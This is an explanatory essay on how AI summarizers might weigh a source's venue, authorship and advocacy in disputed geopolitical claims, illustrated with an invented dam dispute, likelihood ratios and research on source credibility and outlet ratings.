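# How language models should weigh venue, authorship and advocacy when summarizing geopolitical claims

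## How geopolitical claims reach a summary

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. People use them to condense long articles and follow the news. Much of that news is disputed, including who holds a town, whose missile hit a hospital, whether sanctions work and who won an election. Governments, companies and campaigners all publish on such questions, and some of what they publish looks like ordinary reporting or analysis. An assistant that summarizes this material has to handle its origin in some way, even if only by ignoring it.

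One person in ten now uses an AI chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The figure is from the institute's yearly online survey, which covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Many more people see AI summaries without looking for them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% of respondents in a multi-country survey had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine during the previous week.

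Most people who use chatbots for news do not seem to open the original article regularly. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source. These figures are rough evidence because people were reporting their own habits. If a summary leaves out who wrote the article, most of its readers will probably never find out.

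### The dam article

An invented dispute can illustrate the problem. Ulvania has built a dam on the river Sarn, upstream of Dorrin. The *Meridian*, a respected newspaper in a third country, prints an article about the dam on its opinion page, written by a senior fellow at the Sarn Basin Institute. The article contains a measurement (the dam cut the river's flow into Dorrin by 40%), a causal claim (the cut caused Dorrin's crop to fail) and a recommendation (other countries should impose sanctions on Ulvania).

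A note under the article gives the author's title and the institute's name but omits that Dorrin's government funds the institute, although anyone can find this in the institute's annual report. A week later, Dorrin's state news agency carries the same text. Dorrin's embassy then pays a business website to run it as sponsored content, in the style of the site's own articles.

Suppose an opinion article claims that a dam cut a river's flow by 40%, that the cut destroyed the harvest, and that sanctions should follow. The first claim is fairly easy to check with a river gauge below the dam and an agreed period to measure over. The second is harder because the summer was also dry, so somebody has to estimate what the harvest would have been with the river at its usual level. The case for sanctions depends on the facts, but also on what a country wants and what it is willing to risk, so measurement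 can't settle it. Opinion articles tend not to separate these claims, and a summary that reads "the dam's 40% cut in flow, which destroyed the harvest, calls for sanctions" presents all three as established.

### Venue, authorship, advocacy and attribution

Venue is the outlet and the part of it (news page, opinion page, paid section) where a text appears, so the *Meridian*'s front page and opinion page are different venues. Authorship covers who wrote or commissioned a text and their expertise, affiliations and interests. For the dam article, this includes the senior fellow, any knowledge the fellow has of rivers, and the money from Dorrin.

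Advocacy is communication meant to move readers toward a conclusion chosen in advance. It may be true or false. The fellow may have settled on sanctions before he started writing and still have copied the 40% correctly from a gauge. Attribution, unlike the rest, is something the summarizer does. It means saying in the text who asserts a claim instead of stating the claim as fact. For example, the summarizer would write "the author says the dam cut the flow by 40%" instead of "the dam cut the flow by 40%".

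Venue is an unreliable substitute for authorship and advocacy, even though it is the easiest of the three to look up. An honest hydrologist might publish careful flow data through Dorrin's state agency because no other outlet in the country would carry it. A lobbyist might get an article into one of the world's best newspapers. A ministry might choose a conclusion before the research begins, then pay for a calmly worded report full of charts and footnotes.

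Chinese newspapers provide a large-scale example of articles whose venue does not reveal who wrote them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers ran these articles, so anyone who judged the ones in commercial papers by the masthead would have mistaken government copy for the newsroom's own work.

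In the dam example, the *Meridian* and the state agency publish the same text, by the same author, about the same river, so only the venue differs. If an assistant ought to treat the two versions differently, the reason must be something the venue adds, such as an editor who might have caught a wrong number or a government that would have blocked a correct but awkward one.

### Three routes into an answer

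A claim from the dam article can enter an assistant's answer because the model trained on the article, the assistant fetched it from the web, or the user pasted it into the conversation. The route strongly affects how much information about the article's origin accompanies the claim.

Developers train a language model by collecting billions of web pages, reducing each one to plain text, and having the model predict what comes next. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out that people adjust for the source of what they read, while language models process everything "as equivalent samples". The files often keep each page's address, but ordinary training leaves it out. Other details may not be kept. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with four well-known ways of preparing web text (FineWeb,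 DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and found that none of the four extracts metadata such as the publication date.

Some tools keep more than an article's body text. *Infini-News* (2026), which describes a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles, uses software that removes menus, advertisements and boilerplate but saves the title, author and date. Whether such software also keeps an "Opinion" banner or a "Sponsored" tag presumably depends on how each site builds its pages.

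Gao and colleagues restored the address by placing the web domain in front of every document for the first 90% of training. They dropped it for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained this way matched a conventionally trained model's average score on ten tests, using a third less data. The address could also steer the finished model. It scored about seven percentage points higher on a commonsense test when the question followed a trivia site's address than when it followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. So a model can learn a good deal from where a text came from if that information is included in training. But the domain alone is a coarse signal. It would identify the dam article as the *Meridian*'s without showing that it ran on the opinion page.

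Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) write in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that models are "often oblivious to the source(s)" of their knowledge. They trained a model to link each piece of knowledge to a document identifier and then cite that identifier, which worked in experiments on synthetic data. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) addresses the same problem using document titles as identifiers.

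Even a model that remembered every document's web address would miss much of the text that originates with a state. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that share long runs of wording with articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news domains, and the addresses of the rest would not reveal the state's involvement. If enough people copy the dam article onto forums and blogs, a model may learn "the dam ruined the harvest" as something that people generally say.

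The share of state media in training text can also depend on the language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media pages made up 0.19% of a 2025 English web crawl and 17.8% of the Uyghur text in a multilingual collection. Its count of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. If few people write in Dorrin's language, the state agency's account of the dam could be a large part of a model's training text about the dam in that language. Some developers intervene before training starts. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering training data to address Russian state propaganda.

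Retrieval, in which an assistant fetches and reads outside documents before answering, gives the model more information. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer guide to web search in Claude, says each result includes the page's address, title, date of last update and content. No field names the author or labels the page as "opinion" or "sponsored". The model can still identify the author if the content includes a byline, or recognize an opinion piece if the newspaper puts "opinion" in its addresses. In newer versions, Claude can also write code to filter the results before it reads them. This saves computation, but a careless filter could remove a one-line disclosure at the foot of the page.

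A site's name affects which search results models choose. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models search tasks in shopping, hotel booking and scholarly literature, with a title, content and address for each result. They compared pairs in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better item from a site it avoided, the model chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. Hiding the names and addresses weakened the preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also reports strong source preferences, which are similar across models and can change with the context. The experiments by Song and colleagues do not cover news, but if Walmart's name can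 sway a model, a famous newspaper's name probably can too.

A user may paste text without its source. Suppose someone copies six paragraphs from the middle of the dam article, without the headline or the note about the author, and types "summarize this". Anthropic lists analyzing content already in the conversation among the requests Claude answers directly, without a search, though developers can change how readily it searches. So by default Claude doesn't look for the source, and has just the text and whatever it learned about the Sarn in training.

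A model's summary can include things the model learned in training rather than from the document, and the user has no easy way to tell. Asking the model is not a reliable test. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines what models reply when asked whether an answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. The researchers could change that reply by adjusting internal values the model had stored while processing the question and answer.

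### "Summarize this article" and "what happened?"

The Reuters Institute found that among people who use chatbots for news, 35% had used them to get the latest news, 34% had asked for summaries, and 33% had asked how reliable a source was.

"Summarize this article" is a question about a text. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people judge summaries, uses a strict test: a sentence is faithful only if the source document directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. The test does not measure whether the document is correct. Suppose an article reports a 40% fall on the Sarn, but the gauges show 25%. A summary is still faithful if it gives 40% as the article's figure, but not if it substitutes 25% without saying so.

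When a user asks "What happened to the Sarn?", the dam article is only one piece of evidence about the river, and a weak one where gauge readings exist. A good answer would start with the readings, bring in the drought, and perhaps never mention the senior fellow. If the readings are public, "A senior fellow argues that the flow has fallen" would be a bad answer because it presents a recorded fact as an opinion.

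An assistant that confuses the requests and corrects an article it was asked to summarize may hide what the article argued. According to *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), a system that corrects news summaries too aggressively can change the original emphasis or interpretation while improving the factual support. An Ulvanian official who has to rebut the dam article needs a summary that keeps its mistakes.

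The opposite confusion is probably worse for the ordinary reader. Someone asks what happened to the river, the search finds the dam article, and the assistant presents a summary of Dorrin's case against Ulvania as the answer. If the search also finds the copies on the state agency's and business websites, the 40% figure may seem to have three sources when it has only one.

Attribution removes some of the trouble. "In an opinion article, a senior fellow argues that the dam cut the flow by 40%" is faithful to the article and remains true even if the 40% figure is wrong. That sentence is enough for someone who asked for a summary, but nearly useless to someone who asked about the river. Strict faithfulness can also keep useful context out of a summary. Suppose the model has information, from training or from a search, that Dorrin's government funds the institute. By the test in *Averaging Bias*,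 a summary sentence that mentions the funding is unfaithful because the article never mentions it, though many readers would want that sentence more than any other.

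## How much a source's word should count

Readers would want the sentence about Dorrin's funding because the money affects how far they should believe the senior fellow. Source credibility is the usual term for how far a source deserves belief, given its competence and its willingness to tell the truth. Probability theory offers a way to quantify it, and the sources that rate highest aren't always the ones one would expect.

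### Credibility as a likelihood ratio

Suppose the quarrel over the dam turns into a border war, and reports come in that Dorrin has lost the town of Keth to Ulvania. Before seeing any of them, a reader thinks the loss as likely as not: a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

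The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a source is to assert a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. An independent reporter near the front might report the loss with probability 0.8 if it has happened and 0.1 if it hasn't. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. The table adds a lobbyist on Ulvania's payroll and Dorrin's own state news agency. All the probabilities are invented, and the last column is for a reader who initially thought the loss unlikely.

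| Who reports that Dorrin lost Keth | Chance of the report if true | Chance of the report if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, starting from 0.5 | Belief afterwards, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reporter | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Lobbyist for Ulvania | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Dorrin's state news agency | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

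If Keth has fallen, the lobbyist is more likely than the reporter to announce it. But he would probably announce it even if Keth had not fallen, so his report only raises the reader's probability that Keth has fallen from 0.50 to 0.61.

Dorrin's agency hides four defeats in five, but its report of this one is the strongest evidence in the table because the agency would almost never invent a defeat for its own side. A statement that hurts the party making it is called an admission against interest, and American courts accept some hearsay for the same reason. If the agency announced that Dorrin had captured a town, the claim would serve its own interests, as the lobbyist's does, and would be about as weak as evidence. A single reliability score for the agency would therefore underrate its admissions of defeat and overrate its claims of victory.

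Admissions need some care, though. The agency's ratio of 20 depends on the 0.01, which is the hardest number in the table to estimate. If Dorrin is asking its allies for weapons, it may have a reason to look desperate. If that raised the 0.01 to 0.1, the ratio would drop from 20 to 2. In the dam article, Dorrin's state agency also seems to admit bad news when it reports that Dorrin's harvest failed, but the failed harvest is Dorrin's whole case for sanctions.

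A source's silence is also evidence. If the lobbyist says nothing about Keth, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.4, or one eighth, and the reader's belief falls from 0.50 to 0.11. The lobbyist would announce the loss on the slightest excuse, so he apparently has none. The state agency's silence lowers the belief only to 0.45, because the agency is usually silent about defeats. An assistant given only one pasted article can't see which sources have stayed silent, but an assistant that searches sometimes can.

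Now suppose ten websites run the lobbyist's press release. Once he has sent it out, the sites are equally likely to copy it whether Keth is safe or has fallen, so the ten copies together still carry a ratio of 1.58, and the belief should stay at 0.61. A reader who mistook them for ten independent reports would raise 1.58 to the tenth power, get odds of about 99 to 1, and be 99% sure. Some networks of websites exist largely to produce such copies.

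Psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, as Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley did in 1953. A source can have one without the other, and the difference matters even when the likelihood ratios are about the same. An honest villager who watches the road out of Keth but has trouble telling the two armies' uniforms apart might report the loss with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Her ratio of 1.5 is slightly worse than the lobbyist's. But if ten such villagers on ten different roads all reported the loss, and their errors were independent, the reader's probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.98. Ten lobbyists working for the same client would provide very little more evidence than one.

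The ratio has to cover what the source says as well as who the source is. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, combine a message and its source into one likelihood ratio. As this predicts, their two experiments found that the strength of an argument and the reliability of its source multiply rather than add, so a reliable source helps a strong argument more than a weak one.

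### When the reader doesn't know how reliable the source is

Readers aren't given the probabilities in the table, and they usually have to judge the claim and the source at the same time, each in light of the other. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this in 2003. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains the model and tests it by simulation. In the model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer whose reports have nothing to do with the truth, and the reader doesn't know which.

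Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar websites could each report a different event, and each event has a one in ten chance of having happened. Half the sites are reliable and report an event if and only if it happened. The other half report at random, with a 50% chance of reporting an event whether or not it happened. In the 100 cases where the event happened, all 50 reliable sites report it, and so do 25 of the 50 unreliable ones. In the 900 cases where it didn't happen, none of the 450 reliable sites report it, but 225 of the 450 unreliable ones do. Of the 300 reports, 75 are true and 50 come from reliable sites. One report therefore raises the probability that the event happened from 0.10 to 0.25 and lowers the probability that the site is reliable from 0.50 to 0.17. If the event had initially had a probability of 0.9, the same report would have raised the probability that the site is reliable to 0.64.

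People seem to reason roughly as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for the model when they tested how participants revised their beliefs and their trust when sources were independent or shared a background. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, also studied how people's opinions of a source and of its message affect each other. It would take separate experiments to find out whether language models revise their beliefs in the same way.

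The procedure is sensible, but a reader who starts out believing Dorrin's account of the river will come to trust whoever repeats it, and will then believe the next thing they say. Merdes and colleagues also examine a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows for sources that are systematically wrong. In that model, the reader's starting assumptions can even decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. They conclude from their simulations that neither model solves the problem of how to get reliable knowledge from testimony alone. If an assistant's training text leaned heavily on one government's version of events, the assistant will rate that government's outlets as reliable because they agree with its training text. An outside check, such as an outlet's record on claims that somebody later verified, would avoid this circularity.

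### True sentences that mislead

An advocate can mislead readers with only true statements by choosing which ones to print. *Filtered Evidence*, a reference page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, uses that term for evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The dam article could easily be an example. Suppose the Sarn has ten gauges and the senior fellow quotes the three that show the largest falls. Anyone who checks his figures will find that they are correct.

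In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

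The same true report of three heads can justify different conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report flips 4, 6 and 9 whatever they were, each head has a ratio of 2. Together they give a ratio of 8 and a probability of 0.89 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, so the ratio is 1/16 and the probability is 0.06. If the speaker wants listeners to think the coin favours heads, and picks any three heads whenever there are at least three, the report shows only that the coin landed heads three times or more. That happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70% of the time with one that favours tails, so the ratio is 1.42 and the probability is 0.59.

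To correct for this, a model should update on the fact that this speaker, with these aims, chose to say this. For the dam article, that means asking what the fellow would have written if the dam had hardly affected the river. If he could still have found three gauges with large falls (one below a new irrigation canal, perhaps), then quoting them is weak evidence about the dam. If large falls are rare on a healthy river, the article is stronger evidence, even though he went looking for them.

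The strength of the case also matters. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky describes a listener whose belief should rise steadily while a clever advocate keeps producing points, then drop sharply when the advocate says "Therefore", which shows that he has run out. Another commenter objected that an advocate may be limited in how many points he can make. Opinion pages do set word limits, so the end of an 800-word article doesn't show that the writer had nothing left. But he presumably used his best material, and if that was three gauges and a quotation from a farmer, it counts against his claim.

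This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* ends with a warning against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes. A reader who already knows the case for Ulvania has no reason to suppose that there are further facts in its favour, and still has to account for three gauges that really did fall. The discount is for someone hearing one side for the first time, as most people who ask for a summary probably are. For them the obvious remedy is to hear the other side too. Courts rely on this, because prosecution and defence between them have a motive to present every piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, and much worse when there are many. If drought was the main cause of Dorrin's ruined harvest, neither Dorrin's lobbyist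 nor Ulvania's may be keen to explain how Dorrin's own farms waste water.

### What a biased source won't do

Some claims are safe to believe even from a source one distrusts. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Bounded Distrust*, imagines a liberal who sees Fox News report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium with live footage. The liberal thinks Fox is badly biased but rightly believes the report, because inventing a shooting would be a far bigger scandal than slanting the coverage of one. In terms of the table, Fox is very unlikely to report a shooting that never happened, so its ratio for this claim is huge, whatever its ratio on tax policy.

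Alexander's example from the other side of American politics is a *Washington Post* article about Abraham Lincoln and Karl Marx, which he thinks would leave most readers believing that the two were friends. By his account, the article mostly kept to literally true statements. It said Lincoln was nearly guaranteed to have read Marx regularly, because he read a newspaper that Marx wrote for. It mentioned that Marx had written to Lincoln but left out that presidents get thousands of letters. An article like this is risky to summarize because its accuracy depends on small hedges. If a summary shortens a sentence beginning "that might be because" into a plain statement, it becomes less accurate than the original propaganda.

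It helps to notice when a source avoids stating a claim outright. If a senior fellow writes that "the harvest failed within months of the dam's closing" but never that the dam caused the failure, he may know that he couldn't defend the stronger claim. A summary that says the dam caused the failure attributes to him a claim he avoided making.

Alexander admits that reading sources this way is a hard skill, and that for people without it "universal distrust might be a safer strategy than universal credulity". Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, accepts the central idea but adds that the skill is often "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to stop working once people rely on it. If publicists learn that assistants believe any claim with an exact time and place in it, they will supply times and places. The Fox example also may not apply to every outlet. Fox has rivals who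 would expose a fake shooting, but a state outlet in a country with no other press may face no such risk at home, so it could be willing to fabricate a good deal more.

### Costless talk and selective disclosure

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how much a listener can learn from someone who wants to steer them, when lying carries no direct penalty and the listener can't check. Suppose the fall in the Sarn could be anything from 0 to 100%, all values equally likely. The fellow knows the true figure but wants readers to believe one ten points higher, and they know he does. An exact figure from him is then useless, because if readers took it at face value, he would add ten points, so they would subtract ten, so he would add twenty, and so on.

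A vaguer statement can still be credible. In the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the fellow can convey at most whether the fall was under or over 30%. Readers who hear "under" settle on 15%, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "over" settle on 65%. If the true fall is 20%, he would like them to believe 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so he has no reason to lie. But if he wants readers to believe a figure 25 or more points too high, nothing he says carries any information. An assistant should probably read "40%" in an uncheckable article by an interested author as "a fairly large fall", however precisely the figure is stated.

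Readers do better when a source can withhold facts but can't lie about them, a case Paul Milgrom analysed in 1981. Suppose many institutes each have a gauge reading that they can publish or withhold, and all want to show that dams do harm. If readers assumed that an unpublished reading was about average, every institute with an above-average reading would publish. Readers would then lower their guess about the rest, and the institutes with the highest remaining readings would publish too. This continues until only the institute with the weakest reading has any reason to withhold it, so readers who assume that an unpublished reading is the weakest end up learning all of them.

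The argument works only if readers know that the gauge readings exist and notice when they are missing, which is a lot to expect of someone skimming a summary. An assistant can point out the omission with a remark such as "the article gives figures for three of the river's ten gauges", but only if it knows from something other than the article that the Sarn has ten.

### The objection that judging by source is a fallacy

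Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The level of the Sarn doesn't depend on who pays the senior fellow's salary. On this view, an assistant that mentions his funding invites readers to dismiss him without answering his argument, and readers never consider the findings of an honest hydrologist who can publish only through a state agency. The worry is fair, because people do use "look who's paying him" to avoid arguments they can't answer.

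If a source simply states that the flow fell by 40%, the reader has no argument to evaluate and can only consider how reliable the source is. Hahn and colleagues point out that classical logic doesn't take sources into account because it deals only with statements that are clearly true or false, whereas most everyday argument is about things people are unsure of. They also show that an argument's form does little to determine whether it is reasonable. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a textbook fallacy, but "This drug is safe, because fifty studies in the *Lancet* found no side effects" has the same structure and is quite reasonable. The difference is in the likelihood ratio, since fifty careful studies would probably have found side effects if there were any.

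Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) considers how much authority should count when the reader can check the argument. A famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they merely assert it, a listener might reasonably judge the geologist's claim 90% likely to be true and the teenager's 10%. Then both present equally good, full technical arguments, with references that hold up. If the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist now has at most a slight advantage.

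The reason lies in the order of causes. The truth about the rocks produces evidence, and the evidence produces the expert's opinion. An expert's opinion is useful because it suggests that there is good evidence somewhere behind it. Someone who can already see the evidence learns little more from the opinion, just as someone who knows that a sprinkler is running learns nothing more about whether the path is wet from hearing that it usually runs at night. In symbols,

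P(claim is true | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

and statisticians would say that the argument "screens off" the opinion. So the genetic fallacy is a real mistake when a reader ignores an argument that they could have checked. When they couldn't have, going by the source is perfectly good reasoning.

Yudkowsky allows that authority never quite loses all its weight, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. The economist Robin Hanson commented that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. Much later in the same thread, a commenter pointed out that popular cranks do well with audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical argument. Assistants ought to worry about this, because one hidden flaw is enough to invalidate an argument,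 so a half-checked argument can be worse than none.

A summarizer with search can compare the reported 40% fall with the published gauge readings, check whether a quoted report contains the quoted words, and confirm that the dam closed before the harvest failed. Using only the text, it can redo the arithmetic or notice that the conclusion depends on a premise the author never supplied. When a claim passes such a check, the institute's funding hardly matters to that claim. If the river authority's own data show a 40% fall, a summary that casts doubt on the number because Dorrin's ally reported it makes readers' beliefs less accurate.

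An author's expertise and interests should carry real weight when a language model can't fully check a claim. The model can't check a casualty count from a town no outsider has entered, an official's account of a private meeting, or anything for which the only data come from one of the governments in the dispute. Without a search tool, it also can't check much in a pasted text about events that happened after its training ended. A claim that a dam caused a crop failure can be partly checked. Rainfall records and studies of how the crop responds to drought would help, but the judgement of whoever estimated the dam's share of the damage still counts for a good deal.

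Checking an article's claims doesn't reveal what it leaves out. Suppose the assistant looks up all three gauges the article cites and finds the figures correct. It is still misled, because the fellow who wrote it left out seven others. Knowing who he works for would have prompted the assistant to look for them. So an author's interest remains relevant even after every claim has been verified, mainly as a guide to what might be missing.

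### What readers do with a source's name

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on this. Yale history students read a booklet of four short articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and ended with the name of either a source most students trusted or one most did not. For instance, some students read an article saying that an atomic submarine was practicable, attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Beforehand, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

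The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards, and again four weeks later. Only 61 attended all three times, which gave Hovland and Weiss 244 readings to analyse. They counted the readings that moved a student towards the article's position and subtracted those that moved a student away from it. The net shift was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. For the submarine article, it was 36% for trusted sources and zero for distrusted ones. For the article on cinemas, the distrusted source shifted opinion slightly more, so the source's effect evidently varied by topic.

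The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, getting 84.0% of the quiz questions right after trusted sources and 81.5% after distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss sum up the reaction to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". The name also affected how good the reasoning seemed. Students who already agreed with an article and saw a trusted name under it thought its conclusion justified 72% of the time. Among students who had not agreed beforehand and saw a distrusted name, the figure for the same text was 37%. By the standard of *Argument Screens Off Authority*, letting the name affect this judgment looks like a mistake, since a reader can check whether a conclusion follows from the facts given without knowing the author.

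Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, which left net shifts of about 12% and 14%. Hovland and his colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern, which they named the sleeper effect, when an American army propaganda film influenced soldiers more after nine weeks than after five days. They proposed that people remember what they read but stop connecting it with the source that made them doubt it.

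If readers reliably forgot the source of a claim but remembered the claim itself, an attribution such as "according to Dorrin's state agency" would lose its effect over time. Later work suggests the problem is milder. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. Among people who had a reason to distrust a message, agreement rose over time by a tiny average of 0.08 standard deviations, the same as among people who had read no message. Agreement with credible sources fell by about 0.2. The gap between credible and distrusted sources therefore narrows on average, mostly because people forget what the credible ones told them.

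Agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations when the reason for doubt came after the message and readers had the ability and motivation to think about the message, but it didn't rise when the reason for doubt came first. Kumkale and Albarracín also found that people who remembered the source better showed less of the effect, in the 11 data sets that measured this.

This suggests naming a doubtful source before its claim, though the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The large effects came mainly from notes telling readers that the message was false, and all of those notes came at the end. When the only cue was an untrustworthy source, naming it after the message gave a rise of 0.09, with a margin of error that includes zero, while naming it first gave roughly no rise. Most of the participants were American students, typically in groups of about 27. Still, putting "an institute funded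 by Dorrin argues that" at the start of a sentence takes no more words than putting it at the end.

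## Venue and the reliability of outlets

An assistant that names the source before the claim can often name only the outlet, but the outlet's name carries some information. At a careful newspaper, an editor asks the reporter where the 40% came from, someone calls the river authority, and the paper prints a correction if the figure turns out to be wrong. After some years, outsiders can use the corrections to judge how often the paper makes mistakes. These habits make the paper less likely to print a false claim, which raises the likelihood ratio for claims that go through this process.

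A record is an average, though, and an outlet's error rate can vary widely by subject. Suppose the *Meridian*'s news pages print 1,000 factual claims in a month. Of these, 900 concern routine matters such as football results and budget votes, and 9 of them are wrong. The other 100 concern the war between Ulvania and Dorrin, where reporters can't reach most of the places they write about, and 11 of those are wrong. The paper has a good overall error rate of 2%, but its error rate on the war is 11%. Neither figure shows whether the report about Keth is one of the 11.

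An outlet's poor record does not prove that a claim it publishes is false. Unreliable websites often reprint good articles from news agencies, so a reader who rejects everything on them will reject some careful reporting.

### News pages, opinion pages and paid pages

A newspaper's reputation for accuracy comes mostly from its news reporting and is a weaker guide to the rest of the paper. If the *Meridian* runs the dam article on its opinion page, an editor found the argument worth printing. The editor may have checked that three gauges fell by the stated amounts, but probably didn't send a reporter to read the other seven. The newsroom may have had no part in a paid page, so the quality of the business website's reporters adds almost nothing to the credibility of the version that Dorrin's embassy bought there.

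Wikipedia's editors make this distinction in their public list of source assessments. They rate the *Wall Street Journal* as generally reliable for news and apply a separate rule to its opinion pieces. Most rating schemes give one score to a whole website. If a model learns that score and sees only the *Meridian*'s web domain, it will treat the senior fellow's claims as if they had gone through the checks that apply only to the paper's reporters.

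### How raters score outlets

Several organizations rate outlets. NewsGuard, which sells its ratings to advertisers, researchers and AI developers, gives each site a score from 0 to 100. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes the nine criteria behind the score, which include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A score below 60 marks the site as unreliable. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, the company covers more than 35,000 sources. Media Bias/Fact Check grades factual reporting on a ten-point scale, on which higher scores mean less factual reporting.

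Raters use different criteria, so it matters whether they agree. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together cover 11,520 sites. The rank correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, where 1 means that two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Every rater put the conspiracy site Before It's News well below the *New York Times*.

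The raters agree less about how good a site is in absolute terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, Common Dreams, a left-leaning American site, gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a panel of professional fact-checkers. The same cut-off can also give different results for different sets of ratings. With a pass mark of 0.60, 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated fail, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes Media rated. Much of that gap arises because most of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were poor.

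Lin and colleagues then estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones and merged everything except NewsGuard's scores into a single number per site. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05. Much of the research on language models treats this merged score as the correct rating. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* applies a similar approach to 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries.

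Merging ratings cancels out one rater's quirks but leaves any bias that all the raters share, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Six raters with the same training and the same idea of good journalism aren't independent. Raters also never get to small local papers, yet those in Keth and the towns around it would cover a war on the Sarn best.

### Wikipedia's list, and the politics of raters

*Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a page on the English Wikipedia, summarizes editors' past arguments about outlets that come up repeatedly, and grades those outlets. The main grades are generally reliable, marginal, generally unreliable and deprecated. Editors should almost never cite a deprecated outlet for facts. Anyone can read the discussion behind a grade. The editors describe the page as a summary of discussions rather than a policy, and warn that "context matters tremendously" in using it.

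Wikipedia's editors grade some outlets by subject or period instead of giving each a single score. They have graded the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on most other subjects. The technology site CNET has three grades for three periods, because its standards fell after a change of owner and fell again when it began publishing AI-generated articles. Editors can still cite a deprecated outlet, such as the left-wing American site Occupy Democrats, for its own opinions, but not for facts.

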